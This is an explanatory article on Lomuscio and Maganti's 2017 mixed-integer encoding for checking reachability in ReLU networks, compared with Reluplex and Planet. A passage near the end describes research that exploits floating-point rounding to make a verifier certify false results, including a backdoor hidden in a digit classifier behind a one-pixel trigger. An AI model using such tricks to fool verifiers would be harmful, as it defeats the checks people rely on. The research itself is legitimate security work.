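# Lomuscio and Maganti's 2017 method for checking ReLU neural networks with mixed-integer linear programming

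## What question does the paper ask, and what is needed to follow it?

Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked whether a trained neural network can ever produce a given kind of output from a given range of inputs. They showed how to translate this question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, which ordinary optimisation software can solve. Both were at Imperial College London, and they posted the paper in June 2017, within months of two other methods for the same job, Reluplex and Planet. Other researchers know the paper mainly for its translation, which Dutta and colleagues (2018) cite in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*. Lomuscio's group later built several tools around it.

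### Networks and reachability

A feed-forward network is a neural network whose layers pass numbers in one direction only. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant called its bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. Neurons in the hidden layers then apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(x, 0). If the pre-activation is positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged and is called active. If the pre-activation is negative, the neuron outputs zero and is called inactive. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

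Training sets the network's weights and biases. Lomuscio and Maganti start with a trained network, which is a fixed function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers.

An invented network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

- h1 = max(x − 0.500, 0)
- h2 = max(x − 0.501, 0)
- h3 = max(x − 0.502, 0)
- output y = 1000·h1 − 2000·h2 + 1000·h3

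For nearly every x the output is 0. Between 0.500 and 0.502 it climbs to 1 and drops back again.

The paper defines a set O of outputs as reachable from a set I of inputs through the network if f(x) lies in O for some x in I. In the small network, with I the whole range from 0 to 1, the set "y is at least 2" is not reachable, but "y is at least 1" is, because of the single point x = 0.501.

Suppose someone tests this network at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. All 101 tests return exactly 0, so the tester might reasonably conclude that the output is always 0. A finer grid would catch this spike but would miss a narrow enough one. Grids are also infeasible when there are many inputs, since trying ten brightness levels for each of the 784 pixels in a small image would take 10^784 tests. A single test can prove that an output is reachable, but no finite number of tests can prove that it is unreachable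 unless we know something more about how the function behaves between the test points. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism of test datasets in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. In their view, these datasets offer statistical guarantees at best.

This definition is too general to compute with, because I and O can be any sets. Maganti's *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, the master's thesis on which the paper is based, gives the example of the set of all irrational numbers, which is easy to describe in English but impossible for a program to list. The paper therefore allows only linearly definable sets. A set is linearly definable if it consists of exactly the points that satisfy some finite list of linear constraints, each requiring a weighted sum of the coordinates to be equal to, at most, or at least some constant.

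Geometrically, these are convex regions with flat sides. They include a box around an input, but not a round ball or a region made of two separate pieces, though one can check each piece in turn. One of Maganti's test questions, for example, took three runs of the solver, one for each inequality that the network might violate. The restriction excluded few of the engineering questions people were posing in 2017, since most of them, including the aircraft collision-avoidance queries used for Reluplex, were already lists of inequalities.

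Safety properties tend to concern every input in a range, whereas reachability concerns whether there is at least one such input. A safety property can therefore be checked as a reachability problem by looking for an input that violates it. One of Maganti's cases is a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs, and it outputs one score for pushing the cart left and another for pushing it right. One desirable property is that the score for "right" is at least 100 higher than the score for "left" whenever the cart is within 0.5 of the centre and moving at 0.2 or less, and the pole leans right by 4 to 5 degrees and is turning at 0.1 or less.

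To check this, let I be that range of states, which takes eight inequalities to write down, and let O be the outputs where "right" fails to win by 100. If O is reachable, the solver returns a particular state in which the controller prefers the wrong push, or prefers the right one too weakly, and anyone can feed that state to the network and confirm it. If O is unreachable, the property holds at every one of the infinitely many states in the range. (A small wrinkle: "fails to win by 100" is a strict inequality, and linear programs don't have those. In practice one asks for a margin of at most 100, which counts an exact tie as a failure.)

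### Linear programs, with and without whole numbers

A linear program consists of linear constraints on some variables and a linear objective, which is a weighted sum of the variables to maximize or minimize. For reachability, the objective hardly matters, because the question is whether any values satisfy all the constraints at once. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

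A ReLU is linear on each side of zero but has a kink there, so it isn't linear overall. An active neuron's output equals its pre-activation, which must be at least 0. An inactive neuron's output is 0, and its pre-activation must be at most 0. Once we decide which neurons are active, we can therefore describe the whole network with linear constraints. In the small network, if the first neuron is active and the other two are inactive, x must lie between 0.500 and 0.501 and the output is 1000x − 500. The output is then at least 1 only when x = 0.501.

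The trouble is the number of ways to decide. Three neurons have eight combinations of active and inactive. Fifty neurons have about 10^15.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If each neuron has a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the neuron is active, a single MILP can cover every combination of active and inactive neurons. Mature commercial MILP solvers already existed by 2017. Maganti chose Gurobi, largely because it ranked first on MILPs in a standard solver benchmark.

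These solvers use a search called branch and bound. The solver starts with the relaxation, an easier problem in which each 0/1 variable may take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation is an ordinary linear program, and every solution of the original problem also solves it, so if the relaxation has no solution, the original has none and the search ends. If the solver finds a solution to the relaxation in which every 0/1 variable is 0 or 1, that solution also solves the original problem. Otherwise, some variable has a fractional value, such as 0.4. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, fixing that variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and treats each branch the same way. Whenever a branch's relaxation has no solution, the solver discards the branch and every combination below it.

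The solver saves work by discarding branches early. In the small network, making the first neuron inactive forces x to be at most 0.500, which makes the other two inactive as well. A solver that detects this can deal with four of the eight combinations at once. But in a bad case, the relaxations keep having solutions that don't correspond to the real network's behavior, few branches can be discarded early, and the number of combinations searched approaches 2^n for n neurons.

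This is probably not just a weakness of branch and bound. Deciding whether a MILP has a solution is NP-complete, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Maganti writes that no such algorithm exists, but that follows only if P ≠ NP, which almost everyone believes and nobody has proved. A different kind of solver would not remove the difficulty either. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that the ReLU constraints alone make the verification problem NP-complete, and a later paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), proves the result stated in its title.

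In the 2017 paper, Lomuscio and Maganti mostly write "linear program" where they mean a MILP. The polynomial-time guarantee for linear programs proper does not apply to their method.

### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if its "unreachable" verdicts are always right. It is complete if it can, in principle, settle every question of its kind without false alarms.

A sound method can still raise false alarms. One way to study the small network that takes little computation is to work out a range for each neuron separately: h1 lies between 0 and 0.5, h2 between 0 and 0.499, and h3 between 0 and 0.498. Combining those ranges puts the output between −998 and 998. The output always falls within that range, so the method is sound, but the real range is 0 to 1. If we check whether the output can reach 2, the method cannot rule it out and raises a false alarm, because it treats the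 three neurons as independent when they all depend on the same x.

Complete methods give exact answers but take longer to run. According to Urban and Miné, as of 2021 they took several hours on networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete methods took at most a few minutes on networks of thousands. They also caution that complete methods are generally sound for exact real-number arithmetic, but not necessarily for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

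### Where the paper came from

Lomuscio came to neural networks from logic. The timeline on Lomuscio's homepage runs from a 1999 doctorate in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to the automated checking of multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs act and react to one another. That work produced MCMAS, an open-source program for checking such systems. All of it relied on the assumption that somebody had written the agent as a program. Akintunde and colleagues say they turned to neural networks because the existing methods could offer no guarantee about an agent that had learned its behaviour from data. This background probably also explains the paper's focus on controllers rather than image classifiers.

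Maganti was a final-year student in mathematics and computing and did the research as a six-month master's project supervised by Lomuscio. The thesis covers much more than the paper, including a long second half on controllers that act on their surroundings over a series of steps. According to Maganti's CV, the thesis won a prize for the best final-year project, and Maganti joined Google that September.

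The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. *Publications*, the list kept by Lomuscio's research group, SAIL, gives a venue for nearly every other entry but lists this paper only as a 2017 arXiv preprint. The bibliographic entry *Lalit Maganti* also lists it only as a preprint. Much of the content appeared in print the following year, when Akintunde and colleagues, including both original authors, reused the definitions in a paper at KR 2018, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning.

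### Verification before 2017

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly set out criteria for neural networks in safety-critical roles, including that their outputs are never hazardous, but they offered no procedure for checking whether a network meets them.

Urban and Miné credit the first such procedure to Pulina and Tacchella, who wanted to prove that a network's output always stays within given bounds. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella approximated the curve with a series of intervals and passed the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic. If the solver returned a counterexample that didn't hold for the real network, they made the intervals smaller and tried again. Making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger. Their case study had three hidden neurons,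 and a follow-up reached only 20. Scheibler and colleagues tried something similar on the cart and pole and had the same scaling problem.

Maganti writes that nobody had defined reachability for neural networks before. That is fair if it refers to a general definition, but checking that an output always stays within given bounds already means asking whether any output outside them is reachable, so people were asking reachability questions before they used the term. The main change by 2017 was the ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces that linear constraints can capture exactly, whereas a sigmoid has to be approximated repeatedly.

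In 2016, Bastani and colleagues searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they are very close to one it classifies correctly. This is a reachability question in which the input set I is a small neighbourhood of one input. They ran the network on the original input, noted which neurons were active, and searched only among inputs that kept every neuron in the same state. The network is linear in that region, so a linear program is enough, and the method worked on image classifiers far larger than any network Pulina and Tacchella could handle. Maganti discovered the Bastani paper only after developing the Imperial encoding, and found the two quite similar.

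Bastani and colleagues' method searches only the region where every neuron keeps the state it has at the starting point. In the small network, all three neurons are inactive at x = 0.3, so a search from there is confined to x ≤ 0.500. The output is always 0 in that region, and the search misses the spike just outside it. A failed search proves nothing about the other regions. To cover them, the neurons' states must be unknowns in the problem.

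## How does the encoding work, and is it exact?

To make the neurons' states unknowns, Lomuscio and Maganti use one 0/1 variable and four linear constraints for each hidden neuron.

### Four constraints per neuron

For each neuron, a is the pre-activation, h is the output and δ is a 0/1 variable. M is a large constant, the same for every neuron. The pre-activation is linear in the previous layer's outputs, so only the ReLU needs special treatment. The left column below lists the four constraints from *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, and the other columns show what they reduce to for each value of δ.

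| Constraint | If δ = 0 | If δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ a | h ≥ a | h ≥ a |
| h ≤ a + Mδ | h ≤ a | h ≤ a + M |
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≤ M(1 − δ) | h ≤ M | h ≤ 0 |

When δ = 0, the constraints require h = a, and since h is at least 0, a is too, so the neuron is active. When δ = 1, they require h = 0 and a ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The paper's use of 1 for inactive is easy to get backwards. If a is exactly 0, both values of δ give the same output, so it doesn't matter which one the solver picks.

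That leaves two entries in the table, h ≤ M for an active neuron and h ≤ a + M for an inactive one. Ideally they have no effect at all, because M is so large that no real behaviour of the network comes near the limit. (Anyone implementing this should work from the table. The pseudo-code in Maganti's thesis has the last inequality the wrong way round, so an active neuron would have to output at least M.)

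The paper gives constraints only for layers with a ReLU, but the output layer of its cart-and-pole controller has no ReLU. Applying the four ReLU constraints there would turn every negative score into 0. For each output neuron, Maganti instead gives a single equality that sets the output to the weighted sum plus the bias, so these neurons need no 0/1 variable.

To query the network, one adds inequalities on the input variables that define the input set I and inequalities on the output variables that define the output set O. The objective is the constant 0.

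### Theorem 1

Lomuscio and Maganti's main theorem is that O is reachable from I through the network if and only if this program has a solution. They sketch the proof in a few lines, and the thesis gives it in full.

If O is reachable, some input x in I produces an output in O. We give each variable in the program the value that the corresponding neuron computes on x, and set δ to 0 where the pre-activation is positive and to 1 elsewhere. The input constraints hold because x is in I, and the output constraints hold because f(x) is in O. For each active neuron, h = a satisfies the first three constraints, and the fourth holds if M is at least a. For each inactive neuron, h = 0 satisfies every constraint except possibly h ≤ a + M, which holds if M is at least −a. So the program has a solution if M is large enough.

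Now suppose the program has a solution. Each δ is 0 or 1, and as the table shows, either value makes h equal to max(a, 0). The variables for the first hidden layer therefore equal the values the network would compute from the solution's input. The next layer's variables are then correct too, and so on to the output. The solution's input lies in I and its output lies in O, so O is reachable.

The second half of the proof never uses the size of M, so the only error a badly chosen M can cause is to exclude behaviour that the network has. If M is too small, a "reachable" verdict is still right, but an "unreachable" verdict, the one people want to rely on for safety, may be wrong.

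### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = max(2x − 1, 0)
- h2 = max(1 − x, 0)
- output y = h1 + h2

The output starts at 2 when x = −1, falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and rises to its maximum of 3 at x = 2. The first pre-activation ranges from −3 to 3 and the second from −1 to 2, so M = 3 is just large enough.

Can y be at least 3.5? It can't, but the relaxation doesn't settle the matter. If δ may be any fraction, the second and fourth constraints together allow h to be as large as (a + M)/2. At x = 2, the solver can set δ1 = 0 and h1 = 3, which is correct, and also δ2 = 2/3 and h2 = 1, when the real h2 is 0. That makes y = 4. The solver has to branch, and here the only fractional variable is δ2:

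- With δ2 = 0, the second neuron is active, so x is at most 1 and h2 = 1 − x. The relaxation still allows h1 to reach x + 1, but the sum is then at most 2.
- With δ2 = 1, the second neuron is inactive, so h2 = 0 and x is at least 1. The output is h1 alone, which is at most 3.

Neither branch reaches 3.5, so the verdict is "unreachable", after three linear programs.

At x = 1.75, the first neuron outputs 2.5 and the second outputs 0, so y can reach 2.5. But if M = 2, the fourth constraint limits h1 to 2. The first neuron can then be active only when x is at most 1.5, and inactive only when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the encoding excludes all inputs above 1.5 or below −0.5. The largest remaining y is 2, and the solver wrongly reports that y cannot reach 2.5.

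### Choosing M

The encoding is exact when M is valid, but Lomuscio and Maganti say only that M should be "sufficiently large". Akintunde and colleagues specify that M must exceed the largest possible magnitude of any pre-activation. They cite a 2017 paper by Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess for how to find such a value, but say that they just fix a large enough constant themselves. Later Imperial tools work out a range for each neuron in turn, which gives a value that is certainly safe.

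The thesis has a small gap here. Maganti states the key proposition for all real inputs, but no single M covers them all, since a weighted sum grows without limit as its inputs grow. This is not a problem when I is bounded. But two of the cart-and-pole questions limit the cart's position only from above, at −2, so a valid M for them must rely on another limit, presumably the end of the track at −2.4.

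A larger M makes the relaxation looser. In the example, the relaxation allows y to be as large as M + 1, which is 4 when M = 3 and 1001 when M = 1000. Even at M = 10, fixing δ2 no longer rules out y = 3.5 in either branch, so plain branch and bound has to fix δ1 as well and solves seven linear programs instead of three. This extra work matters when there are a hundred neurons. Maganti advises using the smallest M that works, and users of the thesis's software library set M by hand for each problem.

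Maganti also tried an encoding that doesn't need M. It uses special ordered sets (SOS), which let users of MILP solvers declare that at most one variable in a group may be non-zero. Each neuron gets two non-negative variables: s1, the output minus the pre-activation, and s2, the output. It also gets two 0/1 variables, z1 and z2, which must add up to 1. SOS constraints prevent s1 and z1 from both being non-zero, and do the same for s2 and z2. So either z1 = 1, which forces s1 to 0 and makes the output equal the pre-activation, or z2 = 1, which forces the output to 0.

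The SOS version has no M, so it avoids the risk of choosing a bad value for it. It was slower on most problems but faster on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, in what Maganti calls "very rough experiments", which the thesis doesn't detail. This is limited evidence, and Maganti only recommends further study.

### Rounding errors

Theorem 1 applies to real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. An active neuron's output has to equal its pre-activation exactly, and rounding may make the two differ in the last digit. A solver that enforced exact equality might then find no solution and report a reachable output as unreachable.

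Lomuscio and Maganti deal with this by giving each neuron a little slack. They add a variable ε, which must be at least 0, and loosen two of the constraints:

- h ≥ a − ε
- h ≤ a + Mδ + ε

The solver now minimises the sum of all the epsilons instead of the constant 0, so it finds an exact solution if there is one. Another constraint keeps the sum below a tolerance t. Lomuscio and Maganti set t = 10^−6, reasoning that this is about ten times the machine epsilon (the relative spacing of neighbouring numbers) in 32-bit arithmetic. When the network's inputs are 0/1 variables, they raise t to 10^−4 because of the way solvers handle such variables.

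The tolerance protects against false "unreachable" results caused by tiny mismatches between layers, but it occasionally produces a false "reachable". The network from the previous section, with its spike at x = 0.501, has a true maximum output of 1. But its first neuron has an output weight of 1000, so an ε of 10^−6 on that neuron lets the solver report an output of 1.001. Maganti states, without proof, a theorem that the algorithm with tolerances is still sound and complete. The spike network is a counterexample to the theorem taken literally, though Maganti says just beforehand that the claim holds "modulo the tolerance term chosen".

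Running the input the solver finds through the network shows whether a "reachable" result is false. If it is, the output may still be reachable, since there may be a genuine solution nearby. An "unreachable" result can't be checked this way because the solver returns no input.

A large M also causes trouble here because solvers accept values very close to 0 or 1 for a 0/1 variable. Suppose the solver in the two-neuron example accepts δ2 = 0.00001 as 0, and M is a million. Then Mδ2 is 10. At x = 2 the second pre-activation is −1, so h2 can be anything up to 9, and the solver can accept y = 12 when the true value is 3. The epsilons are all 0 in this solution, so the limit on their sum doesn't rule it out. With M = 3, Mδ2 would be only 0.00003.

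The tolerance of 10^−6 may be adequate for the solver's own arithmetic, which in Gurobi uses 64-bit numbers, but it doesn't cover the rounding that happens when the network itself runs in 32 bits. Machine epsilon is relative, so the gaps between floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. In some of the verified states, the cart controller's two scores differ by at least 100, so one of them has a magnitude of at least 50. 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.000004 apart, which is already more than the tolerance for the whole network.

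### What later work found about rounding

Akintunde and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that rounding in a MILP solver could in theory give invalid results. They called this difficult to avoid but said they had not encountered it. Other researchers then searched for cases where rounding caused invalid results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, list Lomuscio and Maganti's method among the MILP verifiers that work directly in floating point. Their experiments used MIPVerify, a later verifier that also uses Gurobi to solve a MILP. They took images that the verifier had certified as robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels could alter the network's classification, and dimmed each one until the verifier only just certified it. They then had the verifier find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification,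 and added tiny random variations to the resulting image until the network misclassified it when run on a computer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five software implementations of the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The results varied a lot by implementation, and one fast method of computing the network's convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

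The experiment shows that an "unreachable" verdict can be wrong on a normally trained network. It doesn't measure how often ordinary verdicts are wrong, because these images were deliberately placed at the very limit of what the verifier would certify.

Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a margin, for instance by verifying a pixel change of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, does not solve the problem of floating-point error. Floating-point verifiers of this kind, they say, offer no guarantee to which a margin could be added, and somebody who controls the network can scale its scores to make the error larger. The same objection applies to a fixed t.

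The errors can also be large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The result should be 1, but if the computer adds the 1 to the huge number before subtracting, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. They tried 17 huge numbers from 2^54 to 2^70, each with 500 variants of the network, and MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict every time with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK).

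A weight of 2^54 is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers of modest weights, and the attack still nearly always worked. They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered by a single bright pixel in the corner. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this particular attack. They attacked MIPVerify, not the Imperial code, but an error of 1 is a million times larger than Lomuscio and Maganti's usual tolerance.

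Exact MILP solvers exist, but Jia and Rinard see three obstacles to using them: the solvers would probably be too slow, the software that writes the constraints would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provides. Zombori and colleagues go further and call exact arithmetic the wrong goal. In their view, a verifier should model the floating-point program that people deploy, down to the order of the additions.

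*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reasons about the floating-point implementation directly because, it argues, existing techniques cannot certify that the software is free of faults. The problem also affects methods other than MILP. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples for another family of methods, with worse failures in 16-bit arithmetic. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot still describe a significant gap between the soundness of verifiers in theory and in practice.

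### Is it easier than SMT?

When discussing Bastani and colleagues' method, Maganti argues in the thesis that linear programs are generally much more efficient to solve than SMT problems, because linear programming takes polynomial time and SMT is NP-complete. That is fair for their method, but it doesn't apply to Maganti's own encoding, which produces MILPs, and those are NP-complete too.

Akintunde and colleagues proved in 2018 that reachability is not an easy special case either. Their theorem covers a network acting on an environment for a fixed number of steps, and a network on its own is the case with zero steps.

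One half of the proof is short, because running the network on a proposed input quickly checks a claim that the input makes some output reachable. For the other half, Lomuscio and Maganti use a construction from the Reluplex paper that turns any instance of 3-SAT into a reachability question. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r".

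A simple version of the construction needs only one hidden layer. The inputs p, q and r each lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. If they are whole numbers, the neuron max(1 − p − q − (1 − r), 0) outputs 0 exactly when the condition above holds. To force whole numbers, the construction adds two neurons for each input (for p, max(p − 0.5, 0) and max(0.5 − p, 0)) and requires their sum to be at least 0.5, which happens only at p = 0 and p = 1. The network can meet all these output requirements at once if and only if the original conditions have a solution, so a fast method for every reachability question would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

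Reluplex and Planet face the same worst case, so only experiments can settle which method is faster on the networks people actually train.

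## What did the experiments show, and how did the method compare with Reluplex and Planet?

In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti tested the encoding on six trained networks. They examined the cart-and-pole controller, which has three hidden layers of 16 neurons, in the most detail.

### The cart-and-pole controller

Each of their four queries checks for a state in which the score for pushing right does not exceed the score for pushing left by a required margin.

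| Query | Cart position | Cart speed | Pole's lean | Pole's angular velocity | Margin | Such a state exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5° right | 0 | 100 | No |
| 2 | within 0.5 of centre | up to 0.2 either way | 4° to 5° right | up to 0.1 either way | 100 | No |
| 3 | −2 or further left | up to 0.2 either way | 1.5° to 2° right | up to 0.25 either way | 10 | No |
| 4 | −2 or further left | up to 0.4 either way | 2° right to 1° left | 0 to 0.1, turning left | 10 | Yes |

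The first query covers a single state, so running the network once would have answered it.

For the fourth, the solver returned a cart at −2.0 moving left at 0.4, with the pole leaning 0.15° to the right and turning left at 0.1. Lomuscio and Maganti conclude that the controller pushes in the wrong direction here, and they call this a bug. But the query asked only whether "right" can fail to win by 10. If "right" wins by 3, the state is still a counterexample, and the controller still pushes right. So the result proves that the controller does not prefer "right" by the required margin, and nothing more. One run of the network would give the two scores and settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them. (It isn't obvious that pushing left would be a mistake, either. The pole is turning left, and one stops a pole from falling left by moving the cart left.)

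### Running times

The other control networks drive an underpowered car up a hill, hold a pendulum upright, and swing up an acrobot, which is a pendulum with a second joint in the middle. The last two networks sort Reuters news articles by topic and recognise MNIST digits. These are some of the results, with the number of hidden ReLUs added for comparison:

| Query | Layer sizes | Hidden ReLUs | 0/1 variables | Time |
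|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole 4 | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 48 | 42 | 0.04 s |
| Mountain car 1 | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 240 | 117 | 0.06 s |
| Pendulum 4 | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 96 | 48 | 0.65 s |
| Acrobot 3 | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 232 | 173 | 3.31 s |
| Acrobot 4 | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 232 | 192 | 47.28 s |
| Reuters | 1000, 512, 46 | 512 | 526 | 40.30 s |
| MNIST | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | 128 | 8.54 s |

All four cart-and-pole queries took less than 0.1 seconds. The acrobot queries tell us more about scaling. Maganti designed the third and fourth to make the solver search a large part of the state space. The solver found no solution for either, so it had to rule out every possibility. The fourth query has only 19 more 0/1 variables than the third but took 14 times as long.

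The queries in the Reuters and MNIST rows were easier than the layer sizes suggest. For Reuters, Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs. For MNIST, they encoded only the last layers, leaving out the convolutional part that processes the image, so the solver returned 4,608 intermediate values that may not correspond to any image. In both cases they asked for an output that they already knew some input could produce, so the solver could stop at the first solution and never had to prove that none exists. They say that reachability analysis is "not applicable" to these two problems and that they included them only to test scalability. The MNIST time is also uncertain, since the paper's text puts it at just over 2 seconds.

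The encoding calls for one 0/1 variable per ReLU, but most rows have fewer, and the paper doesn't explain why. The first cart-and-pole query still has 31 variables even though its single input state determines all 48 neurons, which doesn't fit the obvious guess that the software dropped neurons whose state is the same throughout the query's range.

A different kind of limit appeared in one pendulum experiment, where the solver returned a state that no real pendulum can be in. The network takes the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle as separate inputs, and Maganti approximated these curves with straight pieces so that linear constraints could describe them. The fourth query was for any state in which the controller applies a torque of 1, and the solver returned a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of 0.55. The network may well output that torque for those inputs, but their squares add up to about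 0.96, and for a real angle they must add up to 1.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead modified the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to work with ReLUs directly.

Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their allowed ranges. The method repeatedly moves one out-of-range value back into range and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. If no adjustment can bring an out-of-range value back into range, the problem has no solution.

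Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, the pre-activation a and the output h, and lets them temporarily violate h = max(a, 0). Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x between 0 and 1, pre-activations a1 = x and a2 = −x, and output y = h1 + h2. Can y be at least 0.5? All the values start at 0, and the search goes like this:

1. y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises h1 to 0.5 to match.
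2. h1 is now 0.5 while a1 is still 0, which no ReLU allows. Reluplex raises a1 to 0.5.
3. Since a1 = x and a2 = −x, x becomes 0.5 and a2 becomes −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, as it should be, so this is a solution.

Reluplex can solve easier problems without choosing which neurons are active. On harder ones, repairing one neuron keeps breaking another, and this can go on forever. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It also tightens the variables' ranges, which often shows that other neurons can only be in one state. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the rest.

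Lomuscio and Maganti tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft's positions and speeds, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five outputs that score the possible manoeuvres.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. Another property was that one of the networks outputs either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" under certain conditions. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network outputs neither. Simulations had already shown that the network disagreed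 with the lookup table, and this result confirmed it.

### Could ordinary solvers do the job?

Katz and colleagues wrote that verifying such networks was "experimentally beyond the reach" of general-purpose linear programming and SMT solvers. As evidence, they tested solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, on two of the aircraft networks. With a limit of four hours per query, Gurobi solved three in a second each and timed out on the other five. Two of the four SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

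For Gurobi, they used a big-M encoding much like the Imperial one, with M "a very large positive constant". They report that Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split cases. A large M causes more splitting, so the timeouts may be due as much to their choice of M as to MILP solvers in general.

Lomuscio and Maganti replied that their approach performed significantly better than the MILP comparison in the Reluplex paper. They wrote that they could handle more than 500 ReLUs "with ease", whereas Katz and colleagues had only gone up to 300.

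The Reuters and aircraft networks pose very different problems. Only the Reuters network has more than 500 ReLUs, and they are all in one hidden layer, whereas the aircraft networks have six. The largest network with three hidden layers in Lomuscio and Maganti's tests has 96 ReLUs. The Reuters query also had a known solution, while most of the aircraft properties required a proof that no violation exists across a wide range of inputs.

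Lomuscio and Maganti acknowledged that a thorough comparison would have to wait until Katz's group released its data. But later in the paper they say that they can't compare results because no other approach to reachability exists, which contradicts their discussion of Reluplex. In the thesis, Maganti explains more straightforwardly that two relevant papers came out late in the project, one without its networks and the other too late for a comparison.

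### Planet and the triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, presented Planet, a tool that searches over the states of the neurons. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula, proposes states for some neurons. A linear programming solver then checks whether those choices are compatible with an approximation of the whole network. If they aren't, Planet looks for a small set of choices that conflict and adds a rule that stops the search from trying that combination again. Once every neuron has a state, the approximation is exact, so any solution also holds for the actual network.

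The approximation depends on knowing a range for each neuron. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation a lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Such a neuron is called unstable, because it may be active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others. On a graph of h against a, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Planet replaces it with the triangle that has those three points as its corners:

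- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The triangle is the tightest set of linear constraints on a and h alone that keeps the whole bent line. Ehlers gets the first ranges by interval arithmetic, then uses the linear program to minimise and maximise each neuron's value in turn. Narrower ranges give smaller triangles, which can narrow the ranges further, so Planet repeats the process until the ranges stop narrowing much.

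In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the solver had to branch to show that y = max(2x − 1, 0) + max(1 − x, 0) can't reach 3.5 when x lies between −1 and 2. With triangles, one linear program is enough. The first neuron's range of −3 to 3 gives h1 ≤ x + 1, and the second neuron's range of −1 to 2 gives h2 ≤ 2(2 − x)/3. Their sum is at most (x + 7)/3, which has a maximum of 3 at x = 2.

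A later revision of *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a big-M encoding can do equally well if it uses each neuron's own limits. In the Imperial notation, where δ = 1 means inactive, the two upper constraints become h ≤ a − lδ and h ≤ u(1 − δ). If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, the upper limit on h is highest when the two right-hand sides are equal, at δ = (u − a)/(u − l). This gives h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), the sloping side of the triangle. Using a single M for both constraints, even one chosen separately for each neuron, is looser unless −l = u.

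Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical on the plain encodings. When Ehlers added Planet's linear approximation to Gurobi's constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Gurobi mainly needed better constraints, which is strong evidence that general-purpose solvers can handle the problem.

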